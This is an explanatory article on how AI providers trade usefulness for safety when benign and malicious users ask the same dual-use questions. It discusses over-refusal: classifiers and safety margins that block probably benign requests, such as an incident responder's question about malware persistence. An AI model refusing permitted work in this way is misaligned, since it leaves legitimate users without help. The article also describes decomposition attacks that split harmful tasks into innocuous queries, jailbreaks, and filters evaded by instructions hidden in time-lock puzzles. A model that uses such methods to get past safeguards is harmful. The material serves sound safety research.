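# The tradeoff between safety and usefulness when AI systems limit what attackers learn from harmless questions

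## What does it mean to limit what an AI system reveals?

Companies that offer AI systems to the public try to keep them from helping people do serious harm, such as breaking into a hospital's computers or making a biological weapon. The usual safeguard is to refuse requests that look dangerous. This works poorly when honest and malicious people need the same knowledge, because their requests look alike.

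An incident responder, the specialist an organisation calls in after a break-in, may find malware (software that damages a computer or takes it over) on a server and ask an AI system how the malware survives a restart. An intruder on another organisation's server might ask the same question, hoping to stay there. Security specialists call this ability persistence. MITRE's *Persistence*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack and defence techniques, defines it as keeping access to a system across restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions. The responder needs to know how the malware persists because a clean-up that misses the method lets the intruder back in. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, give nearly the same example and observe that defender and attacker use identical language and differ only in intent.

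Knowledge of this sort is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. It is common in biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a notice from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, cites captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A benign user, such as the responder, has a legitimate purpose but may ask exactly what an attacker asks.

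The system's response policy, the rule by which it answers, weakens, redirects or refuses each request, determines what the two people get back. A permissive policy would explain the malicious program in full to both of them. A more restrictive one would give both a general account of persistence, much like MITRE's. The system could also refuse, or hand the question to a less capable model, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes for requests that trigger Fable 5's safeguards. If the system has only the wording to go on, no policy can help the responder while refusing the intruder.

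Asking people to state their purpose does not solve this problem, because an intruder can claim to be a responder. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models two requests that asked for identical actions but had different opening words. All three refused one version and carried out the other. Linder and colleagues conclude that a policy should judge a request by its technical substance, because nobody can reliably infer the user's intent from the request.

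### Attackers who ask only permitted questions

Many attackers try to make an AI model produce text that its developer has forbidden. They disguise the request until the safeguards fail, which is known as jailbreaking. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) call these attackers security adversaries in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. Their success is easy to judge by checking whether the model produced the forbidden text.

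Glukhov and colleagues distinguish attackers who jailbreak a model, forcing it to produce forbidden text, from inferential adversaries, who try to work out dangerous knowledge from its permitted answers. An attacker who jailbreaks a model might want it to write malware. One who works by inference might ask questions that students also ask, such as how an operating system starts its programs or what administrators inspect after a break-in, and then write the malware alone. Success for this second attacker is a matter of degree, because they may learn a little or a great deal from the answers.

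The same problem arose earlier in data privacy. Organisations used to remove names from their records before publishing them, assuming that nobody could then identify individuals. But a birth date and a postcode that each fit many people may together fit only one. Glukhov and colleagues recount that researchers re-identified people using such combinations and background information from other sources.

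A safeguard that examines each answer separately has the same weakness. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) consider harmful tasks that an attacker can split into parts that are each permissible and that benign users also request. Blocking a part may turn away a benign user, but answering it may give the attacker a piece that the task needs. Sun and colleagues stress that interpreting each request better cannot solve this problem, because the harm lies in the combination.

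Glukhov and colleagues tested how much an attacker can gain this way. They used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry that an automatic safety filter had flagged as unsafe. Small language models played the attacker. Each broke a question into milder ones, put them to a larger model behind the same filter, and combined the replies. The small models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and run them without the developer's safeguards, so the defender could not control them. On average, this method extracted more information than a standard jailbreaking method, though in one of the four comparisons the difference was small enough to be chance. It also triggered the filter less often. With one of the small models as attacker, the filter raised about 0.3 flags per attack, compared with one to two for jailbreaking, and an attack typically took six exchanges.

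*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) compared the internal activity that different questions produce in a language model. Jailbreaking prompts produced activity similar to that of questions the model refuses, whereas the pieces of a divided-up task mostly resembled harmless questions. A filter trained to recognise dangerous requests therefore has little to detect in those pieces. Keeping a record of each user's earlier questions caught more of these attacks than judging every message alone, although an attacker can split that record by using several accounts.

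### Leakage and utility

If harmless-looking answers can add up to something dangerous, a developer needs a way to measure how much a system has given away. Leakage is how far a system's answers move an attacker towards the correct answer to a dangerous question. For example, an attacker who has no idea which one of four methods works has a 25% chance of picking the right one. The system has leaked little if a conversation with it raises that chance to 30%, but nearly everything if the chance rises to 90%.

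Leakage counts only information that the system adds and that moves the intruder towards the right answer. Repeating a textbook the intruder has already read leaks nothing, and neither does convincing them of a method that fails. Glukhov and colleagues' formula for leakage gives more weight to a shift that leaves the attacker confident. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a set of tests for models with hacking skills, instead scores the harm of each response by how much it would reduce the work a user still has to do before actual misuse.

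A leakage cap is a guaranteed upper limit on leakage over a stated number of requests. The number matters because leakage that is trivial in one answer may not be trivial after a hundred. A cap is much more demanding than a good test result because it must hold against the most effective line of questioning that its assumptions allow. Testers can try only the attacks they think of, so a system can pass every test so far and still have no cap.

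Utility is the value benign users get from the answers, under a stated measure such as the share of their requests that the system answers in full, or how much they learn. The choice of measure can change the result considerably. Sun and colleagues separate benign requests for something an attacker would also need from ordinary traffic unconnected with any attack. This matters because an overall rate can hide losses in the first group. If one benign request in fifty asks for something an attacker would need, a system that blocks half of those and nothing else blocks only 1% of benign requests overall, even though the incident responders making those requests lose half their answers.

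Leakage and usefulness mean little when measured separately, since a system that refuses everything leaks nothing but helps no one. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of what people ask language models about security, notes that the same model may help one person polish a scam email and help another draft a reply to waste a scammer's time. It concludes that improving only the refusal of malicious requests, or only the help to honest users, makes the other worse, so evaluators should measure both together.

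### The frontier

Three hypothetical policies show how the two measures are related. Each receives the same 500 benign requests about computer security. The open policy blocks only requests for complete attacks. The careful policy also blocks detailed questions that it cannot distinguish from steps in an attack. The keyword policy blocks those questions too, plus any request containing words such as "exploit" or "payload".

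| Policy | Benign requests answered in full | Utility | Leakage: rise in the attacker's chance of finding the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 490 of 500 | 98% | 30 percentage points |
| Careful | 460 of 500 | 92% | 5 percentage points |
| Keyword | 400 of 500 | 80% | 5 percentage points |

Suppose that no policy working from the same information could answer more benign requests than the open policy at 30 points of leakage, or more than the careful policy at 5. Both policies then lie on the frontier, which is the best utility any policy can reach at each level of safety, under stated assumptions. On a graph with safety along the bottom and utility up the side, the frontier slopes downwards because more safety along it always means less utility. The keyword policy is a dot below the frontier. A company that replaces the keyword policy with the careful one satisfies 60 more benign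 users and gives up no safety. Moving from the careful policy to the open one satisfies 30 more, but the attacker's gain grows sixfold.

Real frontiers are harder to find because researchers can plot only the results they have observed, and an untried policy may do better. *SNEAK* (2026), a test of whether language models can communicate usefully without giving away a secret, draws a line through the best combinations of utility and leakage in its data. Several models came close to the maximum utility but leaked heavily, while vague messages leaked less but were less useful. Human players did well on utility with far less leakage than the models, so at least part of the models' leakage was due to poor play rather than the task itself.

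A system's operating point is the combination of safety and utility at which a company runs it. Choosing that point is a judgement about risk. Linder and colleagues say this about their own framework, which sorts requests by potential harm and defensive benefit but leaves each organisation to set the cut-off. A single model can have several operating points. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two products in its title are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

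Developers sometimes block requests they believe are harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. Anthropic sets its classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests, to block some requests that are probably benign as well as those that are ambiguous or clearly harmful. That way, a classifier that slightly misjudges a dangerous request will still block it. The company made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, knowing that users would find it frustrating.

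### Which costs can a better classifier remove?

The keyword policy blocks 100 benign requests. Each block is a false refusal, which is any refusal, block or downgrade of a benign user's request. All 100 users have the same experience, but the blocks have different causes.

A better classifier could have distinguished 60 of the requests from attacks. A web developer, for instance, uses "payload" for the data that a page sends to a server, and a classifier that processes the whole sentence will classify the request as harmless. These 60 blocks are an avoidable loss of utility, and they account for the whole gap between the keyword policy and the careful one.

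The other 40 include the responder's question. An attacker sends the same words with the same visible history, so no classifier that uses only this information can tell the two apart. To hold leakage to 5 points, the company has to withhold the full answer from both. This loss of utility is unavoidable for any policy that has the same information and must meet the cap. Better screening of the same text would not lower the figure of 40, but a looser cap would, and so would new information, such as proof that the responder works for the organisation under attack.

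A measured refusal rate combines answers lost to classifier mistakes with answers that must be withheld to limit what attackers learn. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Nobody could tell from that figure alone whether a better classifier would recover most of the lost answers or hardly any.

In August Anthropic retrained its biology classifier, and in its testing the number of biology requests that fell back to a weaker model dropped by about 85%. The classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design as dual-use. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than version 5.1, with a fall of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic describes the newer safeguards as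 equally robust. If they are, most of the blocks that disappeared were avoidable.

A count of blocks does not separate benign users from attackers. The robustness that Anthropic reported testing when it launched Fable 5 was mainly resistance to jailbreaks, not a limit on what a patient questioner can piece together from permitted answers. The block rate can also rise. In June, after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stopped the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. Some of those extra blocks may be necessary for the added protection, and others may be mistakes that a later version will correct.

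## Why does a limit on attackers also bind honest users?

A system with a tight leakage cap usually has to withhold the full answer about malware persistence from the responder as well as the intruder. Four premises lead to that conclusion:

1. Attackers can send the requests that benign users send.
2. The response policy has nothing but the request to go on.
3. The content that helps the attacker is the content the benign user wants.
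4. The leakage cap is well below the leakage from a full answer.

The intruder can copy the responder's exact words, and the policy can base its decision only on those words, so it must treat the two people alike. Even if it decides at random whether to answer, both have the same chance of an answer. Any reply that gives the responder what they want also moves the intruder towards the right method, so the cap limits how often the policy can give such a reply.

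Suppose, as before, that the intruder starts with a 25% chance of picking the right method. A full answer raises that chance to 85%, a gain of 60 percentage points, and a refusal leaves it at 25%. If the cap allows an average gain of 3 points, the system can answer this question in full one time in twenty, because 5% of 60 is 3. The responder therefore also gets a full answer one time in twenty.

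The argument depends on what attackers can do, which may differ from what they usually do. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026), a review of AI systems that can carry out hacking tasks, draws this distinction. An attack command alone does not show a filter whether a responder or an attacker sent it, but the two groups may still send different things in practice. That difference matters for estimating how much harm a system does, whereas the argument about a guaranteed cap requires only that attackers could send the same things as responders.

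### What happens if a premise is false?

Attackers' requests often differ from benign ones, and a good enough classifier can then separate them. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested classifiers that read a language model's internal activity as it processes a request. After training on broad collections of harmful and harmless requests, they separated new examples of that kind almost perfectly. A harder test used 70 pairs of requests. The two requests in each pair had the same topic and a similar form, but one asked for harmful help and the other for legitimate work. With their cut-offs unchanged, the classifiers for five models caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. Other types of classifier trained on the same broad data blocked fewer harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

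When Schwarz trained classifiers on labelled examples of the matched pairs, they could tell the two kinds of request apart in all three models tested. The requests contained the information needed to separate them, so much of the loss was avoidable, though a company with only the earlier results might have concluded that they were inseparable.

However, Schwarz used a fixed set of requests, and no attacker rewrote a harmful request to match its harmless partner. An inferential adversary wants only the explanation, so they can copy the harmless request word for word.

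A policy that can use information beyond the request, such as proof of the user's employer, may be able to treat the two people differently. Linder and colleagues suggest giving verified professionals access to functions that anonymous users cannot reach. Siddik adds that such proof should come from an independent issuer, expire, and be open to revocation and audit. Without these safeguards, the policy again cannot tell a responder from an intruder who has stolen the responder's credentials.

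The responder and the intruder may also need different parts of the answer. Instructions for finding and removing the malware could satisfy the responder without telling the intruder how to install it. Giving only part of the answer does not work for the benign requests that Sun and colleagues separated from ordinary traffic, because the ideal answer to each one provides the same capability as a step in an attack.

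Finally, the cap may be too loose to matter. In the example above, a cap of 60 points would never prevent a full answer, and a cap of 30 would allow one half the time. Even a tight cap has no effect if the intruder already knows the method from a manual, since a full answer then leaks nothing. Refusing would then deny the responder an answer without protecting anyone.

### Requests that partly overlap

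In real traffic, some requests are more typical of benign users and others of attackers. The policy can exploit that difference, but only up to a limit set by a quantity called total variation distance.

Let P(x) be the proportion of benign requests that consist of the request x, and Q(x) the same proportion for attackers. The total variation distance between the two groups is half the sum of the differences over all possible requests:

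TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The distance can be defined equivalently by comparing the fraction of benign requests that fall in a given set with the fraction of attackers' requests that do. The distance is the largest difference between these two fractions for any set of requests. It is 0 if both groups send the same requests in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no requests in common.

The share of benign requests that a policy answers can exceed the share of attackers' requests that it answers by at most this distance. To prove this, let a(x) be the probability that the policy answers x, which lies between 0 and 1. Then:

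benign share − attacker share = Σ a(x) [P(x) − Q(x)]

≤ Σ [P(x) − Q(x)], counting only requests where P(x) > Q(x), = TV(P, Q)

The first line is the difference between the two shares. In the second, we drop every negative term and raise a(x) to 1 in every positive one, and neither step can make the sum smaller. The result is the gap for the set of requests that benign users send more often than attackers do, which is the largest gap any set can produce.

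This is a standard inequality in statistics. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, applies it to software that tries to detect AI-written essays, where a false accusation against a student corresponds to a false refusal. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) proves the equivalent result for detectors, including those that decide partly at random, and shows that the best possible rule reaches the limit. For an AI system that refuses requests, the corresponding policy would answer exactly the requests that benign users send more often than attackers do.

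Suppose the distance is 0.2 and the cap allows the policy to answer at most 5% of attackers' requests. The policy can then answer at most 25% of benign requests, and a better classifier using the same information cannot raise that figure.

The policy may not be able to reach even 25%. In all three hypothetical cases below, the distance is 0.2 and every request asks either how to remove malware or how malware works.

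| How often attackers ask about removal | Benign requests about removal | Attackers' requests about removal | Most benign requests the policy can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely | 25% | 5% | 25% |
| Never | 20% | 0% | 24% |
| Often | 60% | 40% | 7.5% |

If attackers rarely ask about removal, the policy answers every removal question and nothing else, which reaches the limit exactly. If they never ask about it, the policy can safely answer all the removal questions and one in twenty of the others. But if they often ask about it, answering every removal question would mean answering 40% of attackers' requests, so the policy can answer only one in eight. Attackers then get answers to 5% of their requests, and benign users to 7.5% of theirs. The distance alone therefore gives only a ceiling on utility and can make the tradeoff look milder than it is.

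When the distance is 0, the two shares must be equal, because the inequality also holds with the groups swapped. A policy that answers 5% of attackers' requests then also answers 5% of benign ones, as in the responder example.

The distance can be large across all traffic and still be 0 for the people most affected. Suppose again that one benign request in fifty asks for dual-use material, and that attackers ask for nothing else, in the same words and proportions. The distance is then 0.98, and a policy that answers 5% of attackers' requests can still answer just over 98% of benign ones, but only 5% of the benign requests for dual-use material. Garland proves a version of the inequality for subgroups of students. A detector's rate of false accusations in any subgroup is at least its success rate against AI-written essays minus the distance between that subgroup's writing and the AI's. Incident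 responders are like students whose natural style matches the AI's, because their requests match those of attackers.

The distance between benign and attacker requests is hard to measure because a classifier's accuracy gives only a minimum. If a classifier is right 60% of the time on equal numbers of each, Garland's formula (twice the accuracy, minus one) puts the distance at 0.2 or more. A better classifier might reveal a larger distance, as Schwarz's did after training on matched pairs, so poor performance by today's classifier is weak evidence that a loss is unavoidable. Attackers can also reduce the distance by imitating benign users. A company that promises a cap therefore has to plan for the smallest distance attackers could bring about, rather than the distance it found in last month's logs.

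Extra information about each user can increase the distance between attackers and honest users. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), an explanation of the mathematics of AI-text detection, notes that additional text cannot make the best possible classifier worse, though it may not improve it. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) finds that when two sources differ even slightly, enough independent samples from one of them make it identifiable. This is the statistical argument for keeping request histories. If the sources are identical, more samples don't help.

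### Can a filter miss a difference that exists?

A classifier needs computing power as well as information. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study a common arrangement in which a fast filter screens prompts before a slower, more powerful model answers them. They prove that for some models no such filter can work. Given any sufficiently varied source of benign prompts, they construct a model and a source of harmful prompts with these properties:

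- The model carries out the harmful instructions.
- It behaves normally on almost all the benign prompts.
- No filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to make but take a long and predictable amount of computing to solve. In the version that Ball and colleagues use, the solver squares a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by the product of two secret prime numbers. The puzzle's maker knows the primes, which provide a shortcut. Cryptographers believe that everyone else must do the squarings one after another, so extra processors do not help, but nobody has proved this. The later conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), also assumes that one-way functions exist. These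 functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and they allow a puzzle to pass for random data.

The construction uses a puzzle to hide a harmful instruction in the random choices that determine the wording of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and recover the instruction, but the filter does not, and it cannot distinguish the puzzle from ordinary randomness.

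Cryptographers call two sources computationally indistinguishable if no procedure with a limited computing budget can tell them apart by more than a tiny margin. The responder and the intruder are a different case, because their requests are identical and no amount of computing could separate them. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, explains that sources with a total variation distance close to 0 are always computationally indistinguishable, but that computationally indistinguishable sources do not always have a distance close to 0.

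In the construction by Ball and colleagues, the model finds a hidden instruction in nearly every harmful prompt and in almost no benign one, so the distance between the two sources is close to 1. A policy with enough computing power could answer nearly all the benign prompts and refuse nearly all the harmful ones, but a fast filter has to block almost the same share of each.

A company could use a filter as powerful as the model itself against a disguised instruction. Marinov and Fitzgerald note that the theorem does not rule this out, although attackers might fool that filter too. A stronger filter would not help with the responder's question, because the question contains nothing hidden.

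Ball and colleagues also prove two versions that hold against any filter running in polynomial time, the usual standard for feasible computation. One assumes only that one-way functions exist, and the other assumes that public-key encryption exists, but both require the model to cooperate with the attacker using a secret or public key. Another theorem covers filters that check the model's answers, even filters more powerful than the model. It applies when the harm in an answer is very hard to recognise.

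None of these theorems shows that a particular commercial model is vulnerable. Marinov and Fitzgerald stress that the harmful model is a specially built replacement for an honest one. Ball and colleagues concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but argue that flaws in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. They cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer digital money. The attackers exploited a seemingly theoretical weakness to steal more than $60 million.

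The work has limited bearing on inferential adversaries, who have no forbidden instruction to hide from a filter, but it is relevant to how companies interpret their refusal rates. A filter may block benign users because it lacks the computing power to distinguish them from attackers, in which case the company could avoid that loss by giving the filter more.

### Must the system refuse?

The policy has to send the responder and the intruder the same reply, but that reply need not be a refusal. In *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) agree that identical wording cannot reveal a hidden difference in intent, but argue that a safe and useful response may still exist, such as a limited explanation that leaves out actionable help with the harm. Their filter blocked most of the harmful requests in their tests using only the text.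 They did not measure how many benign requests it would block, so they do not claim that such filters face an unavoidable tradeoff.

This is the strongest objection to the argument because it challenges the premise that both people want the same content. The proof uses a single number, a(x), for what both groups receive, which is right when the only choice is between a full answer and none. A partial answer requires two numbers, one for its value to the responder and one for its leakage to the intruder. The proof establishes no relationship between them, so the inequality does not apply to partial answers.

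The cap of 3 points allowed a full answer one time in twenty, so responders got 5% of the full value on average. If a bounded answer leaked only 2 points and gave responders 60% of the value of a full one, the policy could send it to everyone and stay under the cap, raising that average to 60%. But if the responder needs the same detail that helps the intruder, the bounded answer might be worth almost nothing to them. To find out which case is more common, researchers would have to measure both the leakage and the utility of the same answers to the same requests. Xu and colleagues also call for evaluating the two together.

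They also surveyed people on whether an AI system should respond to ambiguous requests at all. They showed respondents seven requests that someone could plausibly make for an ordinary reason, and told them that refusing might turn away normal users and that responding might help malicious ones. The 95 valid responses divided as follows.

| Request | Inclined to respond | Neutral or unsure | Inclined to refuse |
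|---|---|---|---|
| How scammers obtain personal information online, to prevent it | 56.9% | 28.4% | 14.7% |
| Common scams, to check whether the user's parents have fallen for one | 53.7% | 32.6% | 13.7% |
| Common gaslighting tactics, to recognise emotional manipulation | 49.5% | 37.9% | 12.6% |
| How a burglar in the news carried out the crime | 47.4% | 29.5% | 23.1% |
| How hackers in the news broke into a website | 23.2% | 42.1% | 34.7% |
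| How someone made a bomb in a school chemistry lab | 12.6% | 21.1% | 66.3% |
| Which pornographic sites to block for a child | 9.5% | 17.9% | 72.6% |

Respondents did not treat ambiguity as a sufficient reason to refuse. For four of the requests, responding was the most popular of the three options, although a majority favoured it only for the two about scams. The question about hacking, which is the closest to the responder's, left the largest group undecided. Danger alone does not explain the pattern, since more people would refuse the parent's request for a list of sites than the question about the bomb.

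The requests differ in stated purpose as well as subject. The gaslighting and scam questions mention self-protection or concern for family, while the burglary and hacking questions express only curiosity about the news. The survey therefore cannot separate the effect of the topic from that of the reason given. In a separate question, 66.3% of respondents said that an AI system had refused a request they considered legitimate. This is not a false refusal rate, because it counts people rather than requests and depends on respondents' own judgement and memory.

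The survey also had no option for a partial answer. Some people who favoured refusing the hacking question might have accepted a general account of how websites get broken into, and some who favoured responding might have wanted only that.

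## How much usefulness does a provable limit on leakage cost?

In the responder's case, a cap of 3 points allowed one full answer in twenty. That calculation covered a single question and a policy that could only answer or refuse. Attackers ask many questions and policies can allow other responses, so a general result needs a measure of leakage that works for whole conversations. Glukhov and colleagues developed one in their paper for the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations. They used it to prove how much utility one simple policy loses under a cap, and to set an upper bound on the utility any policy could preserve.

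### Measuring what the attacker learns

Let p₀ be the attacker's belief in the correct answer to a dangerous question before the conversation, and p₁ their belief afterwards. Glukhov and colleagues define impermissible information leakage as:

leakage = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

The base of the logarithm only sets the unit, and base 2 gives bits. An attacker whose belief rises from 25% to 85% gains 0.85 × log₂ 3.4, or about 1.5 bits. A rise from 25% to 30% gives the attacker only 0.08 bits.

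Because of the p₁ in front, a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% counts as 0.03 bits, while a rise from 10% to 90% counts as 2.9 bits. Without it, the two would count equally because both are ninefold increases.

Some questions have many dangerous answers. For example, an attacker who wants malware could use any malicious program that works. Glukhov and colleagues collect these answers in a set, called A here, and sum the formula over its members.

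The usual measure is mutual information, which adds up the same expression over every possible answer, including harmless ones. Suppose an attacker thinks four methods are equally likely to work, and a reply convinces them of one that fails. Counting all four methods, the reply conveyed 2 bits. Leakage as Glukhov and colleagues measure it is zero, because the attacker no longer believes in the method that works. They preferred their own measure because a company has no need to stop attackers from becoming confident in wrong answers. *Bits Leaked per Query*, a later paper on attacks against language models, uses mutual information to derive a minimum number of queries for an attack, which falls as each query leaks more.

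Leakage from a single reply can be negative. If a misleading reply lowers the attacker's belief from 25% to 10%, the leakage is 0.1 × log₂ 0.4, or about −0.13 bits.

The average leakage over all the replies an attacker might receive cannot be negative if the attacker's beliefs are calibrated, meaning that their belief after the reply, averaged over the possible replies, equals their belief before it. Suppose half the replies raise a belief of 25% to 40% and half lower it to 10%. The average belief is still 25%, but the rise counts as 0.27 bits of leakage and the fall as −0.13, so the average leakage is 0.07 bits. In general, the graph of p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀) curves upwards, so its average is at least its value at the average belief, p₀, and that value is zero.

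This rule fails when attackers are gullible. A policy could give 8% of attackers the full answer, raising their belief to 85%, and mislead the rest, lowering theirs to 10%. Its average leakage would be almost exactly zero, although 8% of attackers would have most of what they wanted. A calibrated attacker would know how often the system lies and discount its replies accordingly. A company that uses misinformation to meet a cap is therefore relying on attackers not to work out its policy.

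### The guarantee

Glukhov and colleagues call a policy that caps leakage a (k, ε)-information censorship mechanism. The policy must keep expected leakage at or below the cap ε for every set of k questions and every attacker whose initial beliefs belong to a specified collection.

The guarantee covers the worst questions and the worst initial beliefs, but it averages over the system's random choices, so a policy can meet the cap while leaking a great deal to a few attackers. Zamani, Oechtering and Skoglund (2022), in *On the Privacy-Utility Trade-off With and Without Direct Access*, argue that protecting private data in each output can be better than protecting it only on average, and they also study per-output limits. Under a limit on every reply, a policy could never release an answer that leaks more than the cap.

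### Answering at random

To show that a policy can meet the cap, Glukhov and colleagues adapt randomised response, a technique for protecting people's privacy in surveys. They start from an improved version that N. S. Mangat published in 1994. For each request, the system returns the model's real answer with probability t. Otherwise it returns a safe string, such as a blank reply. The probability is:

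t = min(ε / L, 1)

L is the worst-case leakage, meaning the largest expected leakage from a full answer to any single question, for any attacker in the collection. (The proceedings version writes the probability as both q and t.)

The proof starts from the fact that a blank reply leaks nothing. The policy's expected leakage is therefore t times that of the full answer. This is at most t × L, which is no more than ε. Under any measure of utility that gives blank replies a value of zero, benign users' expected utility is also t times what it would be without the safeguard.

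### Adding up the questions

Most caps have to cover many questions. If an attacker can open separate conversations, the system may not know what it has already told them, so each reply needs its own smaller cap. Glukhov and colleagues' composition theorem gives a limit on the total:

total leakage over k questions ≤ kε + D

In this formula, ε is the cap on each question. D, a dependence term, measures how much information each reply shares with earlier ones once the dangerous answer is known. Glukhov and colleagues note that D is zero if the dangerous answer fully determines the model's replies, or if the replies are independent of each other once that answer is known.

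Suppose an attack depends on 20 unrelated details, each with two possible values. The attacker is 89% sure of each detail, so they have about a 10% chance of getting all 20 right. Set A contains every combination of values, because any of them would be dangerous if it turned out to be correct.

A full answer settles one detail. It usually confirms the attacker's guess, which gives them little information, but 11% of the time it corrects a mistake and gives them 3.2 bits. The average is 0.5 bits, so L is 0.5 if no single answer settles more than one detail.

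The company wants total leakage of at most 0.5 bits over 20 questions. D is zero here, so:

- ε = 0.5 / 20 = 0.025
- t = 0.025 / 0.5 = 0.05

A benign user who asks about one of these details gets an answer one time in 20. An attacker who asks 20 questions gets one answer on average, which raises their chance of having every detail right from 9.7% to 11%. If the system had answered every question, that chance would have risen to 100%.

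The loss of usefulness grows with the number of questions the cap must cover. With the same total cap and the same worst-case leakage, the formula gives these results.

| Questions covered | Leakage allowed per question | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 bits | 100% |
| 5 | 0.1 bits | 20% |
| 20 | 0.025 bits | 5% |
| 100 | 0.005 bits | 1% |

These percentages are per request, not per person. If the system makes a new random choice each time, a benign user who needs only one detail has a 64% chance of getting it by asking 20 times. An attacker who did the same would use all 20 questions on one detail and gain 0.32 bits on average, so the cap would still hold. Someone with a single question may therefore lose much less than 95% of the system's value, although few people would be willing to ask 20 times.

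The theorem can also require more secrecy than is needed to meet the cap. The expected leakage about one detail cannot exceed the attacker's initial uncertainty about it, which is 0.5 bits. If an attack depended only on that detail, the system could answer every question about it and still meet the total cap of 0.5. The formula would still set t at 0.05, because it counts the leakage from a repeated answer as if the answer were new.

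### When the total exceeds the sum

As printed, the theorem can set the limit too low because it does not require set A to include every answer that the attacker considers possible. Suppose an attacker thinks three methods equally likely, and A contains only the first because only that one would be dangerous to know. One reply says whether the second method is correct, and another says whether the third is. Each reply has an expected leakage of 0.195 bits. D is zero, because the correct method determines both replies, so the theorem limits the total to 0.39 bits. But the expected leakage from the pair is 0.53 bits, because two "no" replies reveal the dangerous method by elimination.

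The error is in the last step of the proof, which treats a sum over the dangerous answers as a sum over all answers. The step is sound if A includes everything the attacker considers possible, but leakage is then the same as mutual information, the measure that Glukhov and colleagues set aside. A company could repair the guarantee by capping mutual information for each question, because for calibrated attackers mutual information is never smaller than leakage. However, the company would then also have to restrict replies that lead attackers to wrong answers, which would lower t further.

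The dependence term can be a larger problem. Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy*, study guarantees that limit how much an output changes an attacker's beliefs about confidential data. They construct systems that leak nothing in one output but everything in a few. A simple version of one example uses three facts, each equally likely to be true or false, and a system that chooses at random between two kinds of output:

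- whether the second and third facts each match the first
- whether the number of true facts is odd or even

Either output alone leaves the chance of each fact at 50%, so the measured leakage is zero. The two outputs together reveal all three facts, and an attacker needs three outputs on average to see both kinds. In the composition theorem, kε is therefore zero and D accounts for the entire loss.

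Bai and colleagues concede that their examples are pathological, but they argue that a limit on belief changes does not by itself prevent this kind of collapse. They prove that such limits add up reliably only if a system also satisfies constraints like those of differential privacy, which restrict how much the probability of any output can depend on the secret data.

A company that cannot show that D is zero needs another limit on it. *Pufferfish Privacy* (2022), in which Nuradha and Goldfeld prove the result that inspired Glukhov and colleagues' theorem, gives one based on the number of possible outputs. If the only possible replies are "yes", "no" and a blank, D is at most 1.6 bits for each question after the first. The limit over 20 questions is therefore about 30 bits, 60 times the cap in the worked example. It would be far higher for replies in ordinary prose.

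The theorem also covers only sets of questions fixed in advance, but attackers can choose each question after reading the last reply, as they did in Glukhov and colleagues' experiment. *Pufferfish Privacy* includes a version for adaptive sequences, in which the limits add up with no dependence term. Each limit must hold given everything the attacker has already received, which is hard to ensure if the system cannot link one person's conversations.

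### What could the best policy achieve?

Randomised response is only one policy, so its cost might be avoidable. Glukhov and colleagues also prove an upper bound on utility for every policy that meets the cap. It applies to users who want to learn something, and it measures their utility by the mutual information between the reply and the answer they are looking for:

utility ≤ ε + H + G

- ε is the leakage cap for one question.
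- H is the uncertainty about the user's question that would remain for someone who already knew the answer to the dangerous question. It measures the useful knowledge that lies outside the dangerous knowledge.
- G is the information that the reply gives the attacker about answers outside A, for example by making them more confident in a harmless one.

H and G depend on the dangerous question and the attacker's initial beliefs. The bound uses the combination of question and beliefs that minimizes H + G, so the dangerous question that overlaps most with the user's question usually determines the limit.

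Glukhov and colleagues adapted this result from data privacy. In Zamani and colleagues' version, an organisation wants to release useful data without revealing much about related private data. The cap limits what a reader can learn about the useful data to ε for the part that overlaps with the private data, and there are only H bits to learn about the rest.

The effect of the bound depends on what the benign user wants. The cases below use the cap of 0.025 bits and the dangerous detail from the worked example. G is zero because A includes both possible values of the detail.

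| What the benign user wants to know | Information wanted | Most that any policy can give | What randomised response gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the dangerous detail | 0.5 bits | 0.025 bits (5%) | 0.025 bits (5%) |
| The detail and 4.5 bits of unrelated harmless information | 5 bits | 4.525 bits (90.5%) | 0.25 bits (5%) |
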